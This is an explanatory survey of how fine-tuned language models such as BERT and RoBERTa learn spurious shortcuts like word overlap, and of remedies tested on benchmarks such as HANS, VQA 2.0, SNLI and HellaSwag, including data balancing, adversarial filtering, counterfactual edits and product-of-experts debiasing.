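How available a feature is to a pretrained language model depends on what the model has already learned. This helps explain why BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, fails the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, even though a simple classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations more than 90% of the time.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggest that BERT can represent the intended feature but that word overlap is easier to extract. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The sender trains a classifier on growing portions of the data and uses it to compress the feature's values in the next portion. If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier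 soon becomes accurate and the message is short.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2, which took about 400 bits. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1 (about 300 bits), the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched (about 398,000 bits), the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of its training data contradicted it.

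They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of an intended feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the intended feature was a verb that agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. Every grammatical sentence had both, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Changing "wound" to "wounds" gives a counterexample, which is ungrammatical but still has the shortcut because "lawyer" is singular.

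For each pair of intended feature and shortcut, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed for nearly perfect results. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier one, models could learn it with no counterexamples. They didn't alter a feature's extractability to see whether models' use of it changed, so they don't claim that one causes the other. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), found the same preference when models learn from rewards instead of labels.

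More pretraining can make a model more likely to rely on the intended feature. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks where a linguistic rule and a surface rule both fitted the labels perfectly. In one task, every training sentence with the first label had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained "the", and no other training sentence had either. The test sentences had one property without the other, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

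Most of the models could learn each linguistic feature when it was the only rule that fitted the training data, even after little pretraining. But when a surface rule fitted equally well, all 12 generally adopted it. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and it still adopted the surface rule much of the time.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule. The models pretrained on a billion words began to favour the linguistic rule when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched. On one task, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training examples. Its pretraining text also came from a wider range of sources,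 so its advantage may not be due only to the amount of text.

The preference also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they had a strong tendency to classify sentences by whether they were in title case.

### What counterexamples do

MNLI contains some counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, which are pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 of them among about 393,000 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where half of the pairs are counterexamples to this shortcut. The table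 gives the average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Pretraining allowed these models to learn from a small number of counterexamples in MNLI, but it did not teach them to handle sentences like those in HANS without those examples. Tu and colleagues showed this by removing the non-entailments with the most word overlap from the training data. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. Because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, the models were probably also learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

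The models also had to train for longer to learn the counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the high-overlap non-entailments in the training data took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This fits the worked example, where the intended feature keeps a weak signal after the model has learned the shortcut. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off will stop before the model has fully learned the counterexamples.

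Models need more counterexamples when the counterexamples are harder. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases, using a dataset with 247 pairs of questions that contain the same words but mean different things. They tested the models on PAWS, which has pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". Pretrained models scored only 36–43%, about the same as the 41% for BERT without pretraining. Even when trained on nearly 12,000 PAWS examples, they struggled to reach 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS examples. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar, so 247 counterexamples may be too few.

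Larger models do better in the table, but size alone doesn't remove the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with a spurious feature in either 10% or 90% of the examples. On one instruction-following task, where the models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, going from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for the 3-billion model, 3.2 for the 8-billion model and 4.2 for the 70-billion model. These are small differences on a single task, so they are weak evidence that larger models are more affected, but the largest model was clearly affected too.

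### The same data can lead to different rules

When the training data contain few counterexamples, chance can affect which rule a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

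On MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS non-entailments that test lexical overlap, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that just swap the subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies relied on some shortcuts much more consistently. When the premise was passive, none got more than 4% right.

The researchers think that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a model reaches. But they stopped training after three passes through the data, when accuracy on HANS is still rising, according to Tu and colleagues. Some of the copies may therefore have progressed further towards the same solution, rather than towards a different one.

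One training run is weak evidence of whether a remedy works. On the lexical-overlap non-entailments, the standard deviation between copies of the model was 12 points, so a 10-point gain in a single run may be due to chance.

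## Balancing and filtering the data

A small number of counterexamples can determine whether a model learns the intended rule or the shortcut, so an obvious remedy is to increase their share of the training data. Dataset builders can add examples on which the shortcut fails or delete examples on which it works. Both methods balance the data by weakening the link between a feature and a label.

### Pairing each question with a second photo

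In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a photo. Many questions in VQA, the best-known dataset for this task, were easy to answer without the photo. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to all questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the photos, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when the photo showed one.

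Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset wouldn't have fixed this. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those beginning "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time, so a model could still guess from the wording. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the answers to each question separately:

1. A program found the 24 photos most similar to the original one.
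2. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photo, and their most common answer became its label.

The result, VQA 2.0, is about twice as large as the original. It isn't perfectly balanced. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, often because the question had only one likely answer. For example, almost every banana in the collection was yellow, which limited the answers to a question about a banana's colour. For about 9% of the questions, the ten workers still settled on the old answer.

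The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a model that received only the questions and of the best model that also received the photos.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | Question and photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | VQA | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| VQA | VQA 2.0 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Half of VQA 2.0 | VQA 2.0 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| All of VQA 2.0 | VQA 2.0 | 43.0 | 59.1 |

The better model lost six points on the balanced test. Training it on the same amount of balanced data recovered about two of them. Training on all of VQA 2.0 recovered three more because it has twice as much data. A model that ignores the photos can still get one photo in each pair right, which is why the question-only score is as high as 43% on a balanced dataset.

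### Replacing wrong answers that are easy to spot

Goyal and colleagues knew which shortcut they wanted to remove. Adversarial filtering is for cases where nobody can list the cues in advance, and it uses classifiers to find them. *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video, used the method to choose its wrong answers:

1. A language model writes many more wrong endings than the dataset needs.
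2. The builders split the questions at random and train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily.
4. They repeat this with new splits until the classifiers stop getting worse. People then remove any "wrong" endings that are actually plausible.

SWAG's classifiers used stylistic features such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance. This offered little protection against BERT, a stronger model that soon reached 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT could do well without understanding the events. It scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, and still scored 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled.

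Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag, using the original GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%. Using a better language model to write the endings was essential, because when they filtered endings from SWAG's older model, BERT could still pick the real one about 75% of the time, however many rounds they ran. With GPT's endings for the same kind of captions, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

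By current standards, though, the original GPT writes badly. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, and it found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. One ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". When the researchers removed the text that the endings are supposed to continue, about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same, including some that were wrong both times. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly both with and without the text, and another 24% only with the text.

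### Deleting the easiest examples

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement answers, which most datasets don't have. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a lighter version, AFLite, that only deletes examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data and set those examples aside. Use the fine-tuned model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
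2. Split the remaining examples at random. Train a simple linear classifier on the numbers for one part, and record its predictions for the other part. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of those recorded predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
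5. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

Suppose an example is held out in 50 of the splits, and the classifiers label it correctly in 45 of them. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for deletion. The repetition matters because deleting some examples changes which cues work on the rest. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the data left by the full procedure, but 72.1% when the researchers deleted the same number of examples in one pass with a single model.

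With a lenient threshold, AFLite kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training pairs. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on these pairs and tested it on the HANS non-entailments, which a model that relies on word overlap gets wrong. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
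| AFLite's 182,000 pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The model trained on the filtered data did better than the one trained on the full dataset, with a third as many examples. But a model that simply predicted "entailment" less often would also improve on these pairs, and the table omits the HANS entailment results needed to check for this. Results on a broader set of diagnostic examples were mixed. On those that need world knowledge, the model trained on the filtered data scored 53.9%, compared with 56.4% for the one trained on the random subset.

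Le Bras and colleagues also used a stricter threshold to turn SNLI into a harder benchmark. They tried three models for producing the numbers in step 1, including ESIM, an NLI model older than BERT.

| Model used for filtering | RoBERTa's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa trails people by 3 points after filtering with ESIM, 9 with BERT and 15 with RoBERTa itself, so the gap widens as the filter gets closer to the model being tested. Part of the 30-point drop in the last row therefore probably comes from selecting examples that RoBERTa finds difficult for any reason, and the drop doesn't prove that RoBERTa's skill at SNLI was mostly an illusion. Human accuracy also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

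### Keeping the examples a model wavers on

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, choose examples by how a model's predictions change during training. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they record the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to an example's correct label. The example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

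$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat{\mu})^2}$$

An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, which makes it ambiguous for this model. An example is easy to learn if its probability stays near 0.97 and hard to learn if it stays near 0.05. Most examples in the mapped datasets were easy to learn.

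RoBERTa-large was trained on only the most variable third of each dataset and tested on data made in a different way. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank, and in QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Training set | Out-of-distribution test | All data | Random third | Most variable third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI diagnostics | 61.8 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
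| MNLI | NLI diagnostics | 65.0 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

The gain over the full data is small, about two points each time. The SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, so they are less certain than the others. In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, except on WinoGrande, where it fell by one point.

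Models can need some easy examples to learn a task. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, but it learned the task after they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones. Hard-to-learn examples were often mistakes. The researchers built a simple detector that used confidence to find wrong labels, and relabelled a sample of SNLI pairs by hand. Of the pairs the detector had flagged, 76% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest. A filter that simply keeps the examples models get wrong will therefore collect annotation errors along with counterexamples.

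Gardner and colleagues found direct evidence that this kind of filtering removes artifacts. They ran their statistical test for biased words on SNLI's ambiguous examples and on a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words in the ambiguous examples had a detectable link to a label, and this was true of both common words with weak correlations and obvious give-aways. But they find it unsatisfying that filtering throws out a whole example because of one feature. When a word such as "nobody" almost always goes with one label, filtering could nearly eliminate the word from the data, leaving the model little practice with it.

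### Editing a text to change its label

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) adds counterexamples to the data instead of deleting examples. Paid workers wrote the counterexamples by editing existing examples. They changed positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and the rating went from 3 stars to 8. Workers also edited the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. Each review took about five minutes to edit and cost 65 cents, and the whole project cost \$10,778.

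The edits did not change the genre, so a word like "horror", which had been a sign of a negative review, now appeared in positive ones too. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80% on original test reviews and 51% on edited ones. Adding the edited reviews to its training data raised these scores to 84% and 87%.

Training on edited reviews also improved results on data from other sources. BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, beat BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. The model trained on the half-edited set did 1.7 points worse on the original IMDb reviews.

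The results for NLI are less convincing. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 67.1% on edited test pairs, compared with 55.4% for BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On ordinary SNLI test pairs, the model trained mostly on edited pairs scored 73.5% and the other scored 77.8%. The edits did remove cues, since a classifier that saw only the hypotheses dropped from 60.2% to 44.0% with the same amount of training data. But the edited test pairs came from the same project as the edited training pairs, which gave an advantage to the model trained on them.

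Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of SNLI data and tested it on MNLI. The sets were 8,300 counterfactually augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs from which the augmented set was made. The augmented set gave better results than the 1,700 originals but no better than the ordinary pairs, so the edits helped no more than the same number of new examples would have.

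The model trained on edited data did worse than both other models on one test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This adds a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

They also point to a lack of variety. Because an edited pair repeats most of the pair it came from, the edited dataset had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried to restore variety by having a language model make larger changes to film reviews. In some settings, this worked better than people's minimal edits.

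### How often an edit should change the label

Editing can also fail to remove the original bias. Gardner and colleagues show this by extending their model of biased annotators, in which a mild bias produced 900 examples containing a certain word, 500 with label 1 and 400 with label 0. Suppose editors rewrite all 900 but always keep that word. If every edit changes the label, the edited set has 400 examples with label 1 and 500 with label 0, so the word predicts label 0 as well as it previously predicted label 1. If half the edits in each group change the label, the edited set has 250 + 200 = 450 examples with label 1 and 450 with label 0, so the word no longer predicts the label.

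Gardner and colleagues define a word's edit sensitivity as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains the word:

$$s_i = p(y' \neq y \mid x'_i = 1)$$

Here $y$ is the old label, $y'$ is the new one, and $x'_i = 1$ means that word $i$ is in the edited text. They prove that the word is uninformative in the edited data only if it was unbiased to begin with, if $s_i = 1/2$, or if every edit adds or removes the word. Editors can't add or remove every word in every text, so they should aim to change the label about half the time. (With three equally likely labels, the same reasoning gives two-thirds.)

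The proof assumes that the chance of editing a word is independent of the chance that the label changes, but people pick the words that will change the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline, and they checked it on edited examples from two contrast sets. For BoolQ's yes/no questions, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were linked to "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a detectable link. For IMDb reviews, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.0, and the edited reviews showed about as many artifacts as the originals.

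This analysis covers the edited texts by themselves, so it does not directly apply to the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected. Every edit to those reviews changes the label too, but Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and edits together. In the example above, each label would then have 900 examples, 500 from one set and 400 from the other, so any word that the editors leave alone is perfectly balanced. The words they replace can still predict the label in the combined data, as happens if "amazing" becomes "awful" whenever a positive review turns negative, and "awful" becomes "amazing" in the other direction. Whether that is a fault depends on whether correlations like that between "amazing" and praise count as spurious.

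### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits much cheaper. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for two-word phrases associated with one label in SNLI, such as "nobody is" and "is sleeping". GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of pairs containing these phrases to change the label, leaving the hypotheses the same. For instance, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" becomes a contradiction when the premise is changed to put their trampoline indoors. Language models checked the new pairs, and only the 14,631 they unanimously approved were kept.

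Román Jaimes fine-tuned the small model ELECTRA-Small on these pairs and their originals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The ordinary pairs changed with every pass through the data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from the full dataset. The model classified both a pair and its original correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

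The same process produced the test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other data. The edits may also have introduced a new artifact. They turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so none of the edited pairs is neutral. A model that learned to recognise GPT-5 mini's premises could rule out the neutral label.

*CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once, including gender bias. A language model breaks a text into short statements that each relate two things. After these statements are changed, a language model writes a new text from them.

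### The arms race between datasets and models

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing is not a lasting solution. Each time dataset builders remove the correlations that current models exploit, larger models solve the new dataset, usually within a year or two, and builders respond with more aggressive filtering. The best score rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, from 59% to 86% on SWAG, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

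Some researchers take rising scores on filtered datasets as a sign that stronger models find ever subtler correlations, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task. For SWAG and HellaSwag, classifiers that see only the endings do well, which is separate evidence of shortcuts. The rise on WinoGrande is consistent with either explanation.

Schwartz and Stanovsky think the arms race may still lead to better models. They object to relying on more and more balancing to remove spurious correlations, mainly because they see no good point at which to stop.

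### Balancing words, pairs and longer combinations

Part of this argument is the earlier example of "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good", in which every word is balanced but a model can still memorise the pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that builders would need to balance pairs of words too. Adding four more phrases shows what this involves:

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | positive | negative |
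| With "very" | positive | negative |
| With "not" | negative | positive |
| With "not very" | negative | positive |

Each word is still balanced on its own. "Very" and "good" now occur together once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so that pair no longer predicts the label. But "not" and "good" occur together twice, both times in negative phrases. This correlation comes from the way negation changes the meaning of "good", which the model should learn. To balance it, a dataset builder would have to add cases such as sarcasm, in which "not good" is praise. The example shows that balancing single words isn't enough, but it doesn't show that every correlated pair is a problem.

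Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, which equals 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1, to show what happens when dataset builders go further.

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original data, neither digit predicts the label, but the two together determine it. The added inputs repeat each pair of digits with an asterisk and the opposite label, so the pairs are now balanced as well. A model that uses all three symbols can still get all eight cases right, because the asterisk reverses the label, much as "not" reverses "good". Schwartz and Stanovsky's claim that no model could learn the function from this data is therefore not quite right.

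To remove that pattern, the builder would have to balance three-way combinations too, for example by including "* 0 0" with label 0 as well as label 1. The general claim does hold in the extreme case, because if every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each complete text appears equally often with every label and no model can do better than guessing.

In practice, nobody balances every combination. VQA 2.0 balances the answers to each question, and AFLite stops at a threshold. RoBERTa could still learn enough to score 62.6% after the strictest filtering of SNLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that filters built on stronger and stronger models will move towards balancing every combination, and Le Bras and colleagues do describe AFLite as a way to remove any artifact.

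The closest thing to such a collapse is RoBERTa's failure to learn from the most variable 17% of WinoGrande. Replacing a few of those examples with easy ones fixed this, so it seems that the data still had signal in it and the model needed some easy examples to start learning.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and they cite the results for AFLite and dataset cartography as evidence. They argue that it cannot remove all of them and still leave a dataset worth learning from, so the disagreement is narrower than the phrase "lost battle" in their paper's title suggests.

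### Defaults worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some of these correlations are useful. When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" without context was Joe Biden. If the context is 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it is the first season of *The West Wing*, Josiah Bartlet. A dataset that made all three equally common would stop a model from defaulting to the present-day real world when a question has no context. Common sense also relies on defaults, such as that people are usually happy to get a gift. Writers leave most of this unsaid (by one estimate, a text states only 12% of the information it conveys), so a reader without defaults will understand very little.

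They would rather keep the defaults and teach models when to depart from them, through richer contexts and the option to abstain or ask.

How much balancing threatens default assumptions depends on how builders do it. VQA 2.0 kept the assumption that bananas are yellow because workers couldn't find a photo to contradict it. A pretrained model has also seen most such facts before fine-tuning, so balanced fine-tuning data probably won't erase them, although it could discourage the model from using them. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that a dataset could balance "Biden is the president" and still teach that he was the president in 2022. They also acknowledge that defaults can mislead, as when people assume that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the largest city.

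They make an exception for social biases. A model shouldn't assume that someone in a given profession is a man or a woman, so balancing removes no useful default and is desirable even if incomplete.

Ravuru and Srivastava have since tested a way to do this on online comments, where models can use mentions of race or religion as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. For each shortcut that their system had confirmed, they grouped the training comments by label and by whether the pattern was present, and took equal numbers from each group. They then retrained only the model's last layer on the combined sample, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. Accuracy in the worst group was 70.1%, the same as when people had labelled the demographic groups by hand. For film reviews, where BERT didn't depend on any of the words they tested, balancing those words didn't help.

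## Changing how the model is trained or corrected

Developers can change what a model learns from the data without changing the data itself, or correct the model's answers afterwards. In 2019, three teams proposed nearly the same training method, in which a second, deliberately limited model learns the shortcut so that the main model gains little by learning it too.

### Giving the shortcut to a second model

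The method is known as a product of experts, and it has three steps:

1. Train a bias model that sees only features tied to the shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise.
2. Train the main model on the full input. For each label, multiply the two models' probabilities, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Compute the loss from the result, but update only the main model.
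3. Discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

In symbols, the probability used in step 2 is

$$p(y) \propto p_{bias}(y)\, p_{main}(y)$$

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, the shortcut points to the correct label on 950 and the intended feature points to it on all 1,000. Suppose the bias model gives a 95% probability to whichever label the shortcut points to. The main model starts at 50% for each label, so the combined probabilities equal the bias model's. The pull on the main model, calculated as before, is therefore 0 towards the shortcut and 95 towards the intended feature.

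An ordinary model reaches this point only by learning the shortcut itself, but here the bias model learns the shortcut, and the developers discard that model after training.

The pull towards the shortcut starts at zero and becomes negative as the main model learns the intended feature. When the main model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the combined error is about 0.006 on the ordinary examples and 0.68 on the counterexamples. The pull is then about −28, so training pushes the main model slightly against the shortcut. In ordinary training, a model at the same stage would have an error of 0.1 on every example and a pull of 90 towards the shortcut.

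The method doesn't strengthen the signal for the intended feature. That signal starts at 95, compared with 500 in ordinary training. This fits the results in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, where He, Zha and Wang (2019) found that their models learned slowly and trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four. They also point out that if the bias model is certain and correct on every example, the error is always zero and the main model learns nothing.

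One test of the method put the name of a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. This label was usually correct in training and random in the test set. When it was correct on 90% of the training examples and random on the rest, an ordinary model lost about 20 points of accuracy. The debiased models lost at most about 5, even though the bias model was a classifier that took the whole hypothesis as input and had no information about where the cue was.

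### When the shortcut isn't independent of the rest

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut's features and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the input. If the two are independent once you know the label, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

The bias model supplies $p(y \mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model to learn $p(y \mid x^{-b})$. (When the labels are equally common, $p(y)$ makes no difference.)

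The independence fails if the rest of the input shows when to trust the shortcut. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding two marker words to MNLI hypotheses. The first usually matched the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the main model learned to offset the bias model's mistake, so on its own it gave the label suggested by that marker an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

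Their fix, the learned-mixin, lets the main model set how much the bias model counts on each example:

$$\log p(y) = g(x)\log p_{bias}(y) + \log p_{main}(y) + \text{constant}$$

When the markers in the test were random, accuracy was 63.2% for ordinary training, 71.9% for the plain product and 75.8% for the learned-mixin, compared with 78.9% for a model whose training markers were also random. But with the learned-mixin, the main model can set $g(x)$ to zero and learn the shortcut itself, as it did in some experiments. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they chose its strength using the out-of-distribution test sets, so the results with the penalty are probably too good.

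Independence is also doubtful for real cues like "not" and word overlap, since what they mean for the label depends on the other words.

### Gains on HANS and losses on MNLI

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains the main model and the bias model at the same time. It also proposes debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's loss on each example by $(1 - p_{bias})^\gamma$, where $p_{bias}$ is the bias model's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the reweighting that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline.

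In the 1,000-example dataset, $\gamma = 1$ gives each ordinary example a weight of 0.05 and each counterexample a weight of 0.95. Each group then has a total weight of 47.5, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. With $\gamma = 2$, the default, the totals are about 2.4 for the ordinary examples and 45 for the counterexamples. If the bias model were this confident, the main model could learn the reverse of the shortcut.

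Both teams fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with bias models that saw word-overlap features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Team | Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| | Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.9 | 84.5 |
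| | Product of experts | 66.3 | 84.2 |
| | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma$ tuned on HANS | 72.0 | 82.8 |

These methods gain 4 to 10 points on HANS and lose less than 2 on MNLI. RoBERTa, a better pretrained model, gained more than most of them with ordinary fine-tuning, reaching 74% on HANS.

Simple reweighting beat the product on HANS, but it can't handle every shortcut. In another of Clark and colleagues' experiments, the marker almost never matched the label, so a model could use it to rule out one of the three labels. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so reweighting gave those examples about the same weight. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product raised it to 77.3%.

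He and colleagues reported larger gains on HANS, measured by F1, which combines how many non-entailments a model finds with how often its non-entailment predictions are right. BERT's score on non-entailments rose from 8 to 71 for lexical overlap, from 0 to 41 for subsequences and from 12 to 61 for constituents, without any loss on entailments. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. But the debiased BERT was trained for twice as many passes through the data as ordinary BERT. Tu and colleagues found that ordinary BERT keeps improving on HANS until about the tenth pass, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

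They also tried deleting every example that the bias model labelled correctly. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 51.7%, so reducing the influence of these examples was much safer than removing them.

All these methods require the developer to know enough about the shortcut to build a bias model that will learn it. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MNLI examples that can't be guessed from the hypothesis, but it didn't rise on HANS. Multiplying in a second bias model for word overlap improved accuracy on both. In a study by He and colleagues, however, a hypothesis-only bias model led to large gains on HANS. Longer training or chance differences between runs may explain the disagreement.

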